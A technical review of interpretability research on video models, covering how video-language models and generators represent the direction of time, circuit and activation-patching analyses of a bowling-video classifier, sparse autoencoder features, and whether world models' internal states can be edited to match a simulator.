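A video-language model connects a video encoder to a language model that answers questions. In 2025 these models did badly on reversed clips, though newer ones may do much better. In Matta and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 61.1%, and GPT-4o labelled 87% of clips "forward". *ArrowGEV* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-VL-7B was asked to find an event such as someone opening a door, it still marked a stretch of the reversed video, where the door closes. Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025), in *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, improved such models by rewarding them for interpreting forward and reversed videos differently. All these tests measure only the models' answers, so they can't show whether the encoder failed to represent direction or the information was lost later.

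For InternVideo2, Han and colleagues traced much of the loss to the connector between the two networks. With a Q-Former, which compresses the video into a fixed set of learned query tokens, the combined model stayed near chance even after training on the task. A simpler connector that kept all 16 time steps separate reached 92.0% with 256 tokens. Accuracy was 78.8% with the same number of tokens but only four time steps. Their best complete model scored 98.1%, well above human accuracy. A wrong answer from a video-language model is therefore weak evidence that its encoder fails to represent the order of events.

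Shi, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Causality Matters*, looked for where Qwen2.5-VL-7B combines information from different frames by blocking attention in five neighbouring layers of its language model at a time. They measured how much this changed the probability of the correct answer. Blocking attention between frames lowered the probability most around layer 10, by 4 to 6 points. Blocking the question's access to the frames lowered it most around layer 15. The model apparently compares frames first, then passes the result to the question. *Map the Flow* (2025) also places the exchange between frames in early to middle layers.

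"Causality" in Shi's title refers to causal attention. The language model receives a code for each frame's position. Reversing these codes lowered the probability of the correct answer by less than two points, while reversing the frames lowered it by up to 15. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the causal attention mask, which lets the last frame's tokens attend to every frame but limits the first frame's tokens to their own frame. This asymmetry can indicate order without any codes. But Qwen2.5-VL also merges neighbouring frames before they reach the language model, so the order within each merged pair could be a second source of information.

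### Where a frame-by-frame generator uses the past

Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Causality in Video Diffusers is Separable from Denoising*, use "causality" in the same restricted sense. A footnote defines it as the past determining the future and not the reverse. In their experiments, this means that a frame depends on earlier frames, whether or not anything in the video causes anything else.

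Researchers converted the small version of Wan 2.1 into a generator that makes one frame at a time. Each frame takes many denoising steps, and at every step all 30 layers can attend to earlier frames. In practice, attention to earlier frames decreases in deeper layers, and the late layers attend mainly within the current frame. The fifteenth layer's activations also change little during denoising. The cosine similarity between its activations at different steps stayed above 0.95 over most of the 50 steps, where 1 means the same direction, but fell to about 0.8 between the last ten steps and the earlier ones.

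Attention patterns alone don't show what a network needs, so the researchers removed connections. They stopped the last five layers from attending to earlier frames, and 5,000 steps of further training restored the picture quality. In another test, they skipped 15 middle layers after the first few denoising steps, again with further training. The network can evidently learn to work without these computations, but the need for retraining suggests the original network made some use of them.

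Their redesign, Separable Causal Diffusion, runs an encoder over the earlier frames once per new frame. The encoder produces a context, a set of vectors that a smaller decoder reuses at every denoising step. The decoder itself has no access to other frames. In the version adapted from Wan, the encoder has 25 layers and the decoder ten. With 50 denoising steps, the number of layer passes per frame would fall from

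30 × 50 = 1,500 to 25 + 10 × 50 = 525.

The saving is smaller in the final system, which needs only a few steps. It generated 11.1 frames a second, against 8.9 for a comparable frame-by-frame model, with nearly the same quality score (84.03 against 84.26).

These experiments show where information passes between frames, but not what that information is. The redesign could make the information easier to study, because the decoder learns about the past only through the context. Researchers could probe the context for information about a hidden object or about which event came first.

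### Reversed clips and a generator's likelihoods

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *YoCausal*, tried to separate a generator's sensitivity to the direction of time from its sensitivity to cause and effect. They tested 13 open text-to-video generators, from the AnimateDiff, CogVideoX, Mochi, HunyuanVideo, LTX-Video and Wan families, on 1,232 real clips. For each clip, they added the same noise to the forward and reversed versions and measured the generator's error in removing it, averaged over ten noise levels. A lower error roughly means the model assigns the video a higher probability. The benchmark therefore measures the likelihoods that models assign to existing videos. It doesn't evaluate generated videos or locate representations inside the network.

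The Reverse Surprise Index (RSI) is the percentage of clips for which the reversed version has the higher error, averaged over four collections. Chance is 50%. To isolate causation, Gemini 3.0 Pro sorted the clips by whether one event visibly causes another, and the researchers computed a Causality Cognition Index,

CCI = RSI(causal clips) − RSI(other clips).

The table gives RSI in per cent and CCI in percentage points for some of the generators.

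| | Everyday | Physics | Human actions | Animals | Overall RSI | CCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff-SDXL | 27.8 | 41.7 | 48.7 | 46.5 | 41.2 | −5.1 |
| HunyuanVideo | 25.8 | 64.4 | 86.5 | 31.5 | 52.1 | −0.3 |
| Wan 2.1 (14B) | 37.6 | 70.5 | 66.9 | 38.0 | 53.2 | +5.9 |
| LTX-Video (13B) | 61.2 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 69.5 | 56.5 | −4.3 |
| LTX-Video (2B) | 58.6 | 57.6 | 54.3 | 65.0 | 58.9 | −0.2 |
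| People | 76.6 | 91.7 | 76.0 | 72.0 | 79.1 | +8.7 |

Across the 13 generators, overall RSI ranged from 41% to 59% and CCI from −5.2 to +5.9. The LTX models had the highest RSI but a negative CCI. Xie and colleagues conclude from this that perceiving the direction of time is not the same as understanding causality.

The conclusion is sensible, but the scores support it only weakly. On the everyday clips, 11 of the 13 generators scored between 26% and 38%. A model with no information about direction would score about 50%, so something must make the reversed clips systematically easier to denoise. HunyuanVideo strongly favours reversed everyday clips and forward human actions, while the larger LTX model tends to favour the opposite direction on both. The cause could be how the clips were cut or compressed, or how each autoencoder treats the first frame. An easy check is to score the generators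 on the clips whose direction people couldn't tell, about a fifth of the total. A generator that responds only to visible events should score close to 50% on them.

CCI subtracts biases that affect both groups of clips equally, but it is noisy. Even with an equal split between causal and other clips, its standard error would be about three points, half the best generator's score. Several generators still had a positive CCI at 90% confidence. The text prompt also affects CCI somewhat, since both versions of a clip come with the forward version's caption. Removing the captions for three generators never changed the sign of CCI, but HunyuanVideo's score moved from −0.3 to −3.0.

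Even a precise positive CCI wouldn't show that a model links effects to their causes. The clips sorted as causal probably include more events that look absurd in reverse, such as breaking glass, while the others include more that look nearly normal, such as a car cruising along a road. A generator that had learned only which changes never run backwards would then score higher on the causal clips. The researchers found almost the same amount of motion in both groups, but reversal doesn't change the amount of motion, so this doesn't show that the groups are equally irreversible. Comparing denoising errors between forward clips in which a vase breaks when it is struck and forward clips in which it breaks just before the blow would avoid the problem.

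## The circuit that links an action to its outcome in a video classifier

Chereddy (2026), in *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, tried to trace how a classifier of bowling videos links an action to its outcome. Reading a collision or the order of two events from a model's activations doesn't show how the model gets from one event to the other. Chereddy claims that attention collects evidence about the ball and the pins, and that the feed-forward layers, or MLPs, turn this evidence into a representation of success or failure.

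The classifier, ViViT-B, sorts clips into 400 kinds of human action. It cuts a clip into 3,136 tokens and processes them in 12 layers, numbered from 0. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP, which transforms each token separately. Chereddy gave the classifier two ten-second clips, one showing a strike and the other a ball rolling into the gutter. The model labels both "bowling", and its training never required it to tell a strike from a miss.

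### From the clips to the outcome signal

Chereddy defines the outcome signal as the difference between the activations for the two clips,

Δ = activations(strike) − activations(gutter),

and measures its strength by the length of this vector. At layer 0 a linear probe already separates the clips with 100% accuracy. Chereddy dismisses that result, rightly, because a probe with only two clips to separate can use any difference between them. The signal has a length of about 75 at layer 5 and then grows to more than 250 at layer 11. In layer 10, one attention head follows the ball in the strike clip and focuses on the pins at impact. In the other clip, it focuses on the gutter and later on the standing pins. At the output, the score for "bowling" is 17.0 for the strike and 16.5 for the miss.

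To find out which parts build the signal, Chereddy copied the output of one attention part or one MLP from the strike run into the gutter run. Δ_patch is the change this causes at layer 11, and the percentage of the signal recovered is

recovery = 100 · sign(Δ_patch · Δ) · ‖Δ_patch‖ / ‖Δ‖.

| Layer | Attention copied (%) | MLP copied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.4 | 60.2 |
| 5 | 50.2 | 57.5 |
| 6 | 43.6 | 49.1 |
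| 7 | 40.4 | 42.6 |
| 8 | 37.7 | 42.1 |
| 9 | 44.4 | 58.7 |
| 10 | 47.6 | 43.4 |

The division of labour in the paper's title is based on how much copying each component recovers, which averages 50% for an MLP and 45% for attention. At layer 10, attention recovers more. The average gap is small for such different roles, and recovery percentages can't show that attention "gathers" while MLPs "compose". The roles also partly follow from the architecture, since only attention can bring together information about the ball and the pins in any transformer of this kind.

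A more serious problem is that the formula compares the lengths of two vectors and uses their directions only to choose a plus or minus sign. Suppose the signal is (10, 0) and a patch changes the final layer by (1, 5). The patch has covered a tenth of the distance towards the strike, and most of its effect is in an unrelated direction. But its length is √26 ≈ 5.1, so the formula gives a recovery of 51%. All 14 results are positive, which suggests that the patches do tend to push towards the strike, but the table doesn't show how far. The 14 percentages also add up to 672%, so they can't be separate shares of one signal. Replacing the formula with Δ_patch · Δ / ‖Δ‖², which counts only movement towards the strike, would fix the problem with direction.

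### Necessary, sufficient or redundant

The best single component recovers 60% of the signal, so none is sufficient by the paper's measure. Chereddy didn't patch several components at once, so it is unknown whether a small group would be enough.

The paper's ablation set to zero the 313 tokens that contributed most to the "bowling" label, a tenth of the total, and measured the effect on that label. The score fell by 0.34 for the strike and 0.02 for the miss. Chereddy concludes that the outcome circuit is robust and operates independently of the classification. But the experiment didn't measure the outcome signal. It shows only that the label survives without those tokens, perhaps because the lane and the rest of the alley are enough to identify bowling. Showing that a component is necessary for the outcome signal would require removing it from the strike run and checking whether the signal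 shrinks.

Partial recovery also does not establish redundancy. Ten components are redundant if each supplies the whole signal, since any nine can then be removed, but every one matters if each supplies a tenth of it. Distinguishing these cases would require removing components one at a time and then in groups.

*Lost in Adaptation* (2026) offers a better template for such a test. It reports that weakening attention in selected layers of a video-language model, LongVA-7B, lowered its reasoning score by 35.1% and its other scores by only 2.7% on average. In a second model, InternVL3-8B, completely switching off the selected attention lowered the reasoning score by 58.2% and its other scores by 35.2%, so the damage was much less specific to reasoning.

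### Whether the signal concerns the outcome

The evidence comes from one pair of clips and one model. Any visible difference between the clips contributes to Δ, including the bowlers' clothes and the camera angle. Chereddy acknowledges that background texture could explain the circuit. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so the activations can get larger with depth, and the difference between any two clips can grow with them. The growth from layer 5 onwards therefore doesn't by itself point to an abstract concept, although the paper argues that it does because superficial differences were already present at layer 0.

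The two bowlers may move differently, so part of the signal could be about the person's legs rather than the outcome. The classifier's top five labels include "high kick" and "dancing ballet" for the strike, and "headbutting" for the miss. The score for "throwing ball" also differs, at 9.0 for the strike and 6.4 for the miss.

A simple control would measure the difference between two strikes filmed in different alleys. If that difference also grows to 250, the growth is not specific to the outcome. A better control would use a simulated lane and change only the ball's aim, by a few centimetres.

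Even that would leave a gap between representing an outcome and linking it to an action. A network that registers only fallen pins would separate a strike from a miss perfectly. Testing for a link takes four clips, in which the ball either arrives or doesn't and the pins either fall or stay up. One can then compute

a(ball, fall) − a(no ball, fall) − a(ball, stand) + a(no ball, stand),

where a stands for the activations at some layer. If the network registers only the pins, the terms cancel and the result is zero. A result clearly above the noise would at least show that the network combines the two events, though it could combine them without representing one as the cause.

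### What it takes to call something a circuit

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, defines a mechanistic explanation as one that is localised, is built from parts that combine, predicts new examples and can be tested by intervention. A probe for "strike" would meet few of these criteria, since it doesn't show which frames supplied the information or what later layers do with it. A full circuit account would support predictions that a probe can't, such as that hiding the pins after impact removes the signal but hiding the bowler doesn't.

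There is also a numerical standard. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, treat a network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. A circuit is a subset C of the connections E, and it is faithful if

performance(E) − performance(C) ≤ ε

for some small ε, when the connections outside C carry activations from a corrupted input. Their networks classify photographs. To make the corrupted version of a zebra picture, they cut out the zebra and paint in plausible background, so that connections responding only to the savannah have little to contribute. They use 128 photographs per class and test one connection after another, dropping those the model can do without.

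In ViT-B, an image classifier, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for near-perfect accuracy. That accuracy was measured only on pictures of the target class, so a circuit biased towards answering "zebra" would also do well. Two further results reduce this concern. Joining two circuits produced a classifier that could tell their classes apart. In CLIP, suppressing a circuit for written words cut the success rate of attacks that paste text onto a picture from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. Random circuits of the same size had no comparable effect.

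The bowling study doesn't meet this standard because it identifies no set of connections and never runs the model on a candidate circuit alone. It would be fairer to describe what it found as parts that affect the difference between two clips, rather than as a circuit.

Patching parts one at a time also leaves their interactions untested. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work this out for a component A that feeds a component B. Take the simplest case, in which B copies A, so that b = a, and both are normally 0. Here are two rules for the output:

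y = b and y = b + a(b − a).

Setting A to 1 also sets B to 1, and both rules give 1. Setting B to 1 while A stays at 0 also gives 1 under both rules. The rules differ only when A is set to 1 and B is held at 0, in which case the first gives 0 and the second gives −1.

The number of hidden possibilities grows quickly. If the connections are linear and the output is a polynomial of up to third degree in k components, one-at-a-time patching fixes 1 + 3k of the polynomial's independent dimensions. That leaves 30% undetermined for two components and 71% for five. For 14, the number in the bowling table, the same formula gives

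1 − 43/680 ≈ 94%.

Real networks are less extreme. In 185 runs on language models, Kadu and colleagues found no interaction of this type that single patches missed entirely, though in 171 of those runs, patching both sites made the predicted interaction more than ten times as visible. Hidden interactions can also be small. In a well-known GPT-2 circuit, changing an earlier head altered a later head's effect by only 2.6% of its typical size in the median run. Single patches may therefore be a fair guide to the bowling classifier too, but checking this would require patching both sites together.

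### Why long videos and spare copies make this hard

ViViT has 3,136 tokens, which give 9.8 million ordered pairs per attention head and about 1.4 billion possible connections between positions across its 144 heads. V-JEPA 2 has 8,192 tokens for a 64-frame clip, or 67 million pairs per head. Żukowska and colleagues avoid tracking these connections by treating each head as a single node covering all positions. For an event, this leaves out part of the circuit, because linking a ball to falling pins requires specifying the moments between which information passes.

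*Map the Flow* tested a coarser map of a video-language model by keeping only certain routes, such as attention between frames in the early-to-middle layers. This left 10.8 million of 25.7 million attention connections, and accuracy on a test of temporal questions barely changed, from 51.5% to 51.2%. Blocking the same number of connections at random lowered it to 40.1%. This is good evidence that the routes are sufficient, and the bowling study lacks such evidence. But 10.8 million connections are far too many for a person to check as an explanation. The researchers also had to block nine neighbouring layers at a time, because information got around narrower blocks through the residual connections that carry each layer's input forward.

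Spare copies also mean there may be no single circuit to find. When Żukowska and colleagues repeated their search for the same class with different pictures, the overlap between circuits (shared connections divided by all connections in either) was 0.6 to 0.8. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share 75% to 89% of their connections. The researchers attribute the differences to redundancy in the network, though some could also be noise in the search.

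Retraining a model can move the parts of a circuit. Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, trained nine small video generators and tracked every attention head that connects frames. In the full analyses, roughly 4% to 13% of these heads came to concentrate on particular frames, usually the current one or its neighbours. Such heads always appeared in the first block, but which ones specialised varied with the random seed. One head attended mainly to the next frame in one run and to the previous frame in another. A circuit diagram for one trained model may therefore be wrong for a retrained model with the same design.

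A head that looks specialised isn't necessarily important, either. Ha's team removed ten of these heads and found no significant change in their measure of smoothness between frames, compared with the intact model or with removing ten random heads. That measure mostly follows the amount of motion in the video, so the test couldn't have shown whether the heads matter. According to *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads* (2026), heads that connect frames follow object motion more closely than heads that work within a frame. But *Training-free steering of video diffusion models for functional object interaction* (2026) describes apparent motion heads that point the same way in every scene. Its method discards them before choosing ten others, and any study of motion heads could do the same.

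### Splitting activations into features

Heads and MLPs may be the wrong parts to name, since each can take part in many computations. Sparse autoencoders split activations into smaller pieces. They rewrite each token's vector x as a combination of features from a large dictionary, using only a few at a time:

z = TopK(ReLU(W_e(x − b) + b_e)), x̂ = W_d z + b.

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. Ideally each feature then stands for one thing, such as a hand pushing an object.

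Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 6,144 features, 64 of them active per token, on 10,000 clips of people handling objects. With ordinary autoencoders, the features flickered between frames, because when two features are nearly tied for the last of the 64 places, a tiny change in the picture can switch one off completely and the other on. The correlation between a value in one frame and the same value in the next fell from 0.435 in the original vectors to 0.277 in the features.

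To reduce the flicker, they added a training term that rewards similar features at the same position in neighbouring frames. Some versions also use "Matryoshka" grouping, which trains a fifth of the dictionary to reconstruct the vector on its own. The last column shows how often a linear probe identified the correct action among 174 options.

| | Variation reconstructed (R²) | Frame-to-frame correlation | Action probe (%) |
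|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | – | 0.435 | 17.4 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.454 | 0.277 | 19.1 |
| With temporal term | 0.320 | 0.299 | 20.2 |
| Temporal term and grouping | 0.334 | 0.360 | 20.4 |
| The same, tuned for stability | 0.281 | 0.462 | 20.0 |

Stability comes at the expense of reconstruction, and the steadiest dictionary reconstructs only 28% of the variation. Stability may also be the wrong goal for studying events. A feature for the moment of impact should switch on briefly, and a feature for a moving ball should pass from one position to the next, but the temporal term discourages both. Dokme and Vishwanath acknowledge that pairing fixed positions works poorly when the camera moves.

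The higher probe scores don't show that the features are meaningful. A control dictionary with random, frozen decoder weights scored 19.6%, against 19.7% for a learned one. Removing the ten features that a probe relied on most cut its accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%, while removing ten random ones did not lower it. This doesn't show that the video model itself uses the features the probe relies on. The table also describes DINOv2, which learned from still images. On VideoMAE, the temporal term made almost no difference to the probe.

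In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations*, Tjitrahardja (2026) applied an ordinary sparse autoencoder to V-JEPA 2's representations of clips from head-mounted cameras. In half of the clips, an object changes state, for instance in shape or texture. In a single split of the data, probes detected these changes with an AUC of 0.751 using the autoencoder's 16,384 features and 0.702 using the original vectors. Tjitrahardja could describe five of the ten features that rose most around the start of a change. The clearest responds when a hand shifts its hold on an object.

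These features may have little to do with the change itself. Across clips, when a feature peaked was almost unrelated to when the change began, with a correlation of at most 0.15 in either direction. Tjitrahardja takes this as a sign that the features don't just respond to a fixed time in the clip, but it could equally mean that they do. The changes begin slightly before the middle on average, so a feature that always peaks there would look active around many of them and still show no correlation. The five hand-picked clips per feature can't rule this out, because they were selected for having a peak near the change. Running the same features on clips without a change would help.

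Finding a feature in a video generator doesn't guarantee control over what it represents. In *EraseSAE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) identified features associated with nudity in HunyuanVideo. Subtracting them lowered the rate of detected nudity only from 68.1% to 51.3%. The rate fell to 7.1% when they used the same features to locate the relevant part of the picture and steered that part with a different text prompt.

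## Whether a model's internal state can be set as well as read

A user of an ordinary physics simulator can move a ball by typing in new coordinates, and the simulation continues from the new position. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, tested whether the same is possible in a network that has only learned to predict observations. They define editability as the degree to which setting a model's internal state produces the prediction that the same change in the true simulator would produce. Earlier steering experiments did not make this comparison. Alam measured success with a probe, and Kneifl and colleagues checked whether a generated ball rolled the other way, but not whether its motion matched that of a simulated ball.

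### Two worlds with known rules

The comparison requires a world with an available simulator, so the researchers chose two simple worlds. In Othello, two players take turns placing tokens on an 8 × 8 board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's tokens, which then change colour. The network receives only the list of moves and learns to predict the next one.

Brodjian and colleagues summarise earlier work on Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) read the board from the activations of a network that predicts Othello moves, then changed the activations so that the network predicted moves suited to an altered board. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a linear probe is enough to read the board if it labels discs "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. Hazineh and colleagues (2023) warned that edits can fail in late layers and in shallow networks, even where probes read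 the board accurately.

The second world, Rayworld, is closer to video. Two discs move in straight lines at constant speed across a flat area that widens with distance from an observer. The observer sends out a fan of 128 rays, and each ray returns the brightness of the first disc it hits (0.4 or 0.8), or 0 if it hits nothing, so a frame is a single row of 128 pixels. A frame shows depth only indirectly, because a nearer disc covers more rays and can hide the other. The simulator's state is eight numbers, which give the position and velocity of each disc.

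The researchers trained the same eight-layer transformer, with about 25 million parameters, from scratch for each world and each variant of it. Only the input and output layers differ between the two worlds. Every model predicted nearly as well as the available history allows, so poor prediction can't explain a failed edit.

### One disc edit, three methods

The test starts with a real sequence, stopped at step 20. The researchers change one thing in the simulator, such as the colour of a token or the position of a disc, and run it for one step. They also change the model's internal state to match and let the remaining layers predict the next observation, which should agree with the simulator's.

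Let z be the model's activations at one layer for the latest moment, s* the edited simulator state, and Wz + b the output of a linear probe for that state. The three editing methods are:

- Pseudoinverse injection: z* = z + α W⁺(s* − (Wz + b))
- Gradient steering: z ← z − η ∇L(f(z), s*), repeated 100 times
- Inverse map: z* = g(s*)

Suppose a disc of brightness 0.8 is at depth 8 in the middle of the view, where it lights rays 57 to 72. The edit moves it to depth 4 and a little to the left, where it should light rays 17 to 48. With α = 1, pseudoinverse injection makes the smallest change to z that moves the probe's reading to the new position. Gradient steering uses a small neural network f as its probe. It nudges z in the direction that lowers the error L between the probe's reading and the target, then does the same at every later layer. The inverse map is a network g, trained on ordinary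 pairs of simulator states and activations, that computes a complete replacement for z from the new state.

The main score, the Edit Index, covers only the pixels that the edit should change, 48 in this example. It compares the prediction's error against the edited world with its error against the unedited one:

Edit Index = (error against unedited − error against edited) / (sum of the two).

If the model predicts a brightness of 0.6 on the new rays and 0.2 on the old ones, its error is 0.2 against the edited world and 0.6 against the unedited one. The index is (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5. A perfect edit scores +1, and a prediction that still matches the unedited world scores −1. An edit counts as successful if it scores at least 0.4 and lowers the error over the whole frame by at least a quarter.

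### Readable states that resist editing

The table gives the Edit Index averaged over 1,000 edits. The second column shows how well a linear probe reads the state, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than a constant guess.

| World | Linear probe | Pseudoinverse | Gradient | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, standard rules | 0.98 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Othello, simpler placement | 0.95 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
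| Othello, simpler placement, no flipping | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Othello, standard placement, no flipping | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.87 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
| Rayworld, vanishing discs | 0.91 | +0.02 | −0.09 | +0.51 |
| Rayworld, 8 rays, larger discs | 0.89 | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.71 |

Probes read the state well in every row, and best in the Othello variant where every edit fails. In Rayworld, both probe-based editing methods fail on the discs' positions. After pseudoinverse injection with α = 1, the probe's output matches the target position exactly, but the disc in the predicted frame stays where it was. A probe at the edited layer can therefore score an edit as successful even when the model's prediction doesn't change.

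Part of the decodability also depends little on training. With a nonlinear probe, an untrained Rayworld network scores within 0.03 of the trained one in every version except the one with vanishing discs.

That version is the most relevant to object permanence. A disc disappears at random for 1 to 12 frames, so the model has to carry its position across the gap. A marker on an edge ray signals the start and end of the gap. The inverse map also succeeds here, with only a slightly lower score. But the test leaves out edits that change fewer than two rays, and moving a disc that is still hidden in the next frame changes none. Given how often discs vanish and return, only about one in twenty scored edits should involve a disc that was hidden at the time of the edit. The result is therefore weak evidence that a hidden object's position can be set.

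The researchers also replaced exact positions with categories, grouping positions where a disc lights the same rays. With 8 rays, this raised the gradient steering score from −0.07 to +0.46. Evenly spaced categories that ignored the rays also helped, but less (+0.35 to +0.39). The model's activations seem to be organised more by how a disc looks than by where it is.

### What the inverse map writes

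Brodjian and colleagues conclude that the inverse map writes a partial picture of the next frame, not the simulator's state. When they passed activations from the middle layers straight to the output layer, they found a rough version of the next frame by the third layer and most of it by the fifth. The inverse map becomes effective over the same layers. Its success therefore doesn't mean that the model keeps a record of each disc.

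One control suggests that the transformer may contribute little to these edits. They trained a network the same size as the inverse map to draw the frame directly from the simulator's state, without the transformer. It scored +0.61, about the same as the inverse map's +0.59. The inverse map may therefore do much of the drawing, with the later layers passing the result on.

The researchers found better activations for the edited world by running the model on a complete history in which the disc had always been on its new path. Copying those activations into the original run scored +0.91.

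In the Othello model, pseudoinverse injection and the inverse map work best around the fourth and fifth layers and fail after that. Stopping the last two layers from using earlier moves barely affects the model's predictions. The network apparently computes the board by the middle layers and then computes the legal moves from it, so replacing the board representation there changes the predicted moves.

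### Keeping only what prediction needs

To explain the difference, Brodjian and colleagues use the idea of a causal state, from a field called computational mechanics. (The term doesn't refer to one event bringing about another.) Two histories x and x′ belong to the same causal state if

P(future | x, u) = P(future | x′, u) for every u,

where u stands for future inputs chosen from outside, such as where a camera will point. The causal state is the smallest summary of the past that still allows the best possible prediction. It can leave out parts of the simulator's state, and training then gives a model no reason to keep them.

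Othello with standard placement but no flipping is the clearest example. Every game fills the board with the same checkerboard pattern, so a disc's colour follows from its square. The model doesn't need to store colour separately, so there is no separate colour representation for an edit to change. Under the standard rules, flipping makes colours depend on the whole game, and the board state is probably the simplest summary that works.

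The failure in the third row of the table has, at least partly, a different cause. Even with simpler placement and no flipping, legal moves depend on colour. An inverse map fitted only to step 20 scored +0.86, but it failed at odd-numbered steps, when the other player moves. The model's state can be set at step 20, but the researchers found no single map that sets it at every step.

The account fits Rayworld less well. A nonlinear probe reads the discs' positions and velocities with an R² of 0.97, so the model hasn't discarded them. The causal state determines what information a model must keep, but not the form that information takes. A transformer can also attend to earlier frames at every step, so it has less need to gather everything into one summary.

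This suggests a way to make a model more editable, which the researchers tested by changing the training. Each frame came from a different viewpoint, and the model wasn't given the next viewpoint until it had processed the current frame. The part of the model that generated the next frame could then use only the state already formed, so that state had to work for any viewpoint.

| Editing exact positions | Pseudoinverse | Gradient |
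|---|---|---|
| 8 rays, one fixed viewpoint | +0.21 | −0.07 |
| 8 rays, viewpoint withheld | +0.55 | +0.42 |
| 8 rays, viewpoint withheld, full history available | −0.79 | −0.61 |
| 128 rays, one fixed viewpoint | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| 128 rays, viewpoint withheld | +0.20 | +0.14 |

In the third row, a control, the model can return to the full history after receiving the viewpoint, and the benefit disappears. Showing five fixed viewpoints at once didn't help either, although it made positions easier to read. The gain therefore seems to come from making the model fix its state before it has information about how that state will be used. With 128 rays, however, the scores stayed well below the threshold for success.

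The inverse map was harder to use in the withheld-viewpoint model, where it worked only when the researchers wrote to several layers at once, though it then scored +0.84.

### Whether an edit becomes part of the state

Unlike in a simulator, a disc moved by an edit in the standard Rayworld model does not stay in its new place. In a sample of 32 cases, an inverse-map edit scored +0.61 on the next frame but −0.63 one frame later. The model uses the original frames again at each step, and they still show the disc on its old path. The researchers could make an edit last by calculating where the disc would have been in each earlier frame and having the model redraw those frames. This is easy for discs moving in straight lines, but much harder when the past can't be worked out from the present.

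Editing a model's internal state may change its output because later computation uses the edited value, or merely because the edit pushes the output towards the desired answer. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this in language models trained to write down a running state as they apply a series of operations. They changed one hidden bit of that state inside the network, left the written text alone, and checked the result of the next operation. The result followed the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases in two versions of the task, compared with about 2% for random edits. When they changed the next operation, the answer changed to match.

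The withheld-viewpoint version of Rayworld passes a similar test, because the edit comes before the model receives the viewpoint and the frame has to match both. The standard version lacks this check, so an edit there could simply draw a disc in the next frame.

### A single push that changes a collision

Recurrent networks carry a hidden state from step to step instead of returning to earlier observations, so an edit to that state is more likely to last. Liu and Chen (2026) tested this in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, using a small network that predicts the motion of two colliding discs. The network receives noisy numbers for the discs' states, not video, and its hidden state has 192 entries.

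They first gave the network matched histories that differ only in one disc's velocity at the last step, and recorded the difference between the two hidden states. From 1,024 such differences they extracted a few main directions, the columns of a matrix U. A simple linear formula then predicts how far to move along each one, given the discs' current state and the requested change. The edit is

z* = z + U c,

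where c holds those distances. After this one change, the network runs for 12 steps with no further input.

Four was the smallest number of directions that worked, among those tested. This isn't surprising, since the edits can change four velocity components, two for each disc. In three newly trained networks, edits met all the criteria in 91% to 97% of the cases in which the unedited discs would have collided. In cases without a collision, the rates were 87%, 100% and 71%, and 71% was too low for that network to pass. Random pushes of the same size never passed.

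The collision cases come closest to the test of physical causation, which nobody has yet run on a video generator. The researchers change the network's internal representation of a disc's velocity, and the network must then predict a different collision, or none, and the paths that follow. The main limitation is that the network's training data included trajectories with this same kind of sudden change. It is unknown whether a network trained on ordinary footage would respond as well.

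The results of editing position were inconclusive. The discs' predicted paths passed the accuracy test after the intended edit, but they also passed after a random edit and after no edit. The shifts were probably too small for that test to detect.

### Atari and other game worlds

Larger models that learn game worlds from pixels have been harder to edit. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two of them, IRIS and DIAMOND, on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, linear probes read the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 and 0.81, and the paddle's position almost perfectly. The paddle's position can be read just as well from the raw pixels.

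Zhang then pushed the activations of IRIS along the probes' directions while it played out Breakout. Larger pushes changed the model's predictions more, with a correlation of at least 0.96. Zhang concludes from this that the model uses these representations, but a larger push in almost any direction should change the predictions more, and the experiment didn't compare the probes' directions with random ones. Editability also requires that a push to the left move the predicted ball to the left, which the experiment didn't check.

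Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a more demanding comparison in *RolloutFaith*, using DIAMOND and two other world models on three tasks. They let each model predict four frames by itself, which introduces errors, and then tried to correct its internal state once. As a reference, they copied in the activations that the model computes from the real frame, which improved the next eight predictions in all nine combinations of model and task. Ten editing methods without access to those activations did much worse. For DIAMOND on the survival game Crafter, copying the activations raised accuracy over the later frames by 10.8 percentage points, while the best of the ten methods raised it by 0.3.

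The pattern resembles Rayworld, where a suitable internal state also exists but probes don't lead to it. But Yao and colleagues fitted the ten methods on only 15 to 36 events per task, whereas the Rayworld editors had about 1.2 million examples. In 25 of 90 cases, a method that helped on the validation events did harm on the test events, a typical sign of too little data. Their results are therefore weak evidence that these models can't be edited.

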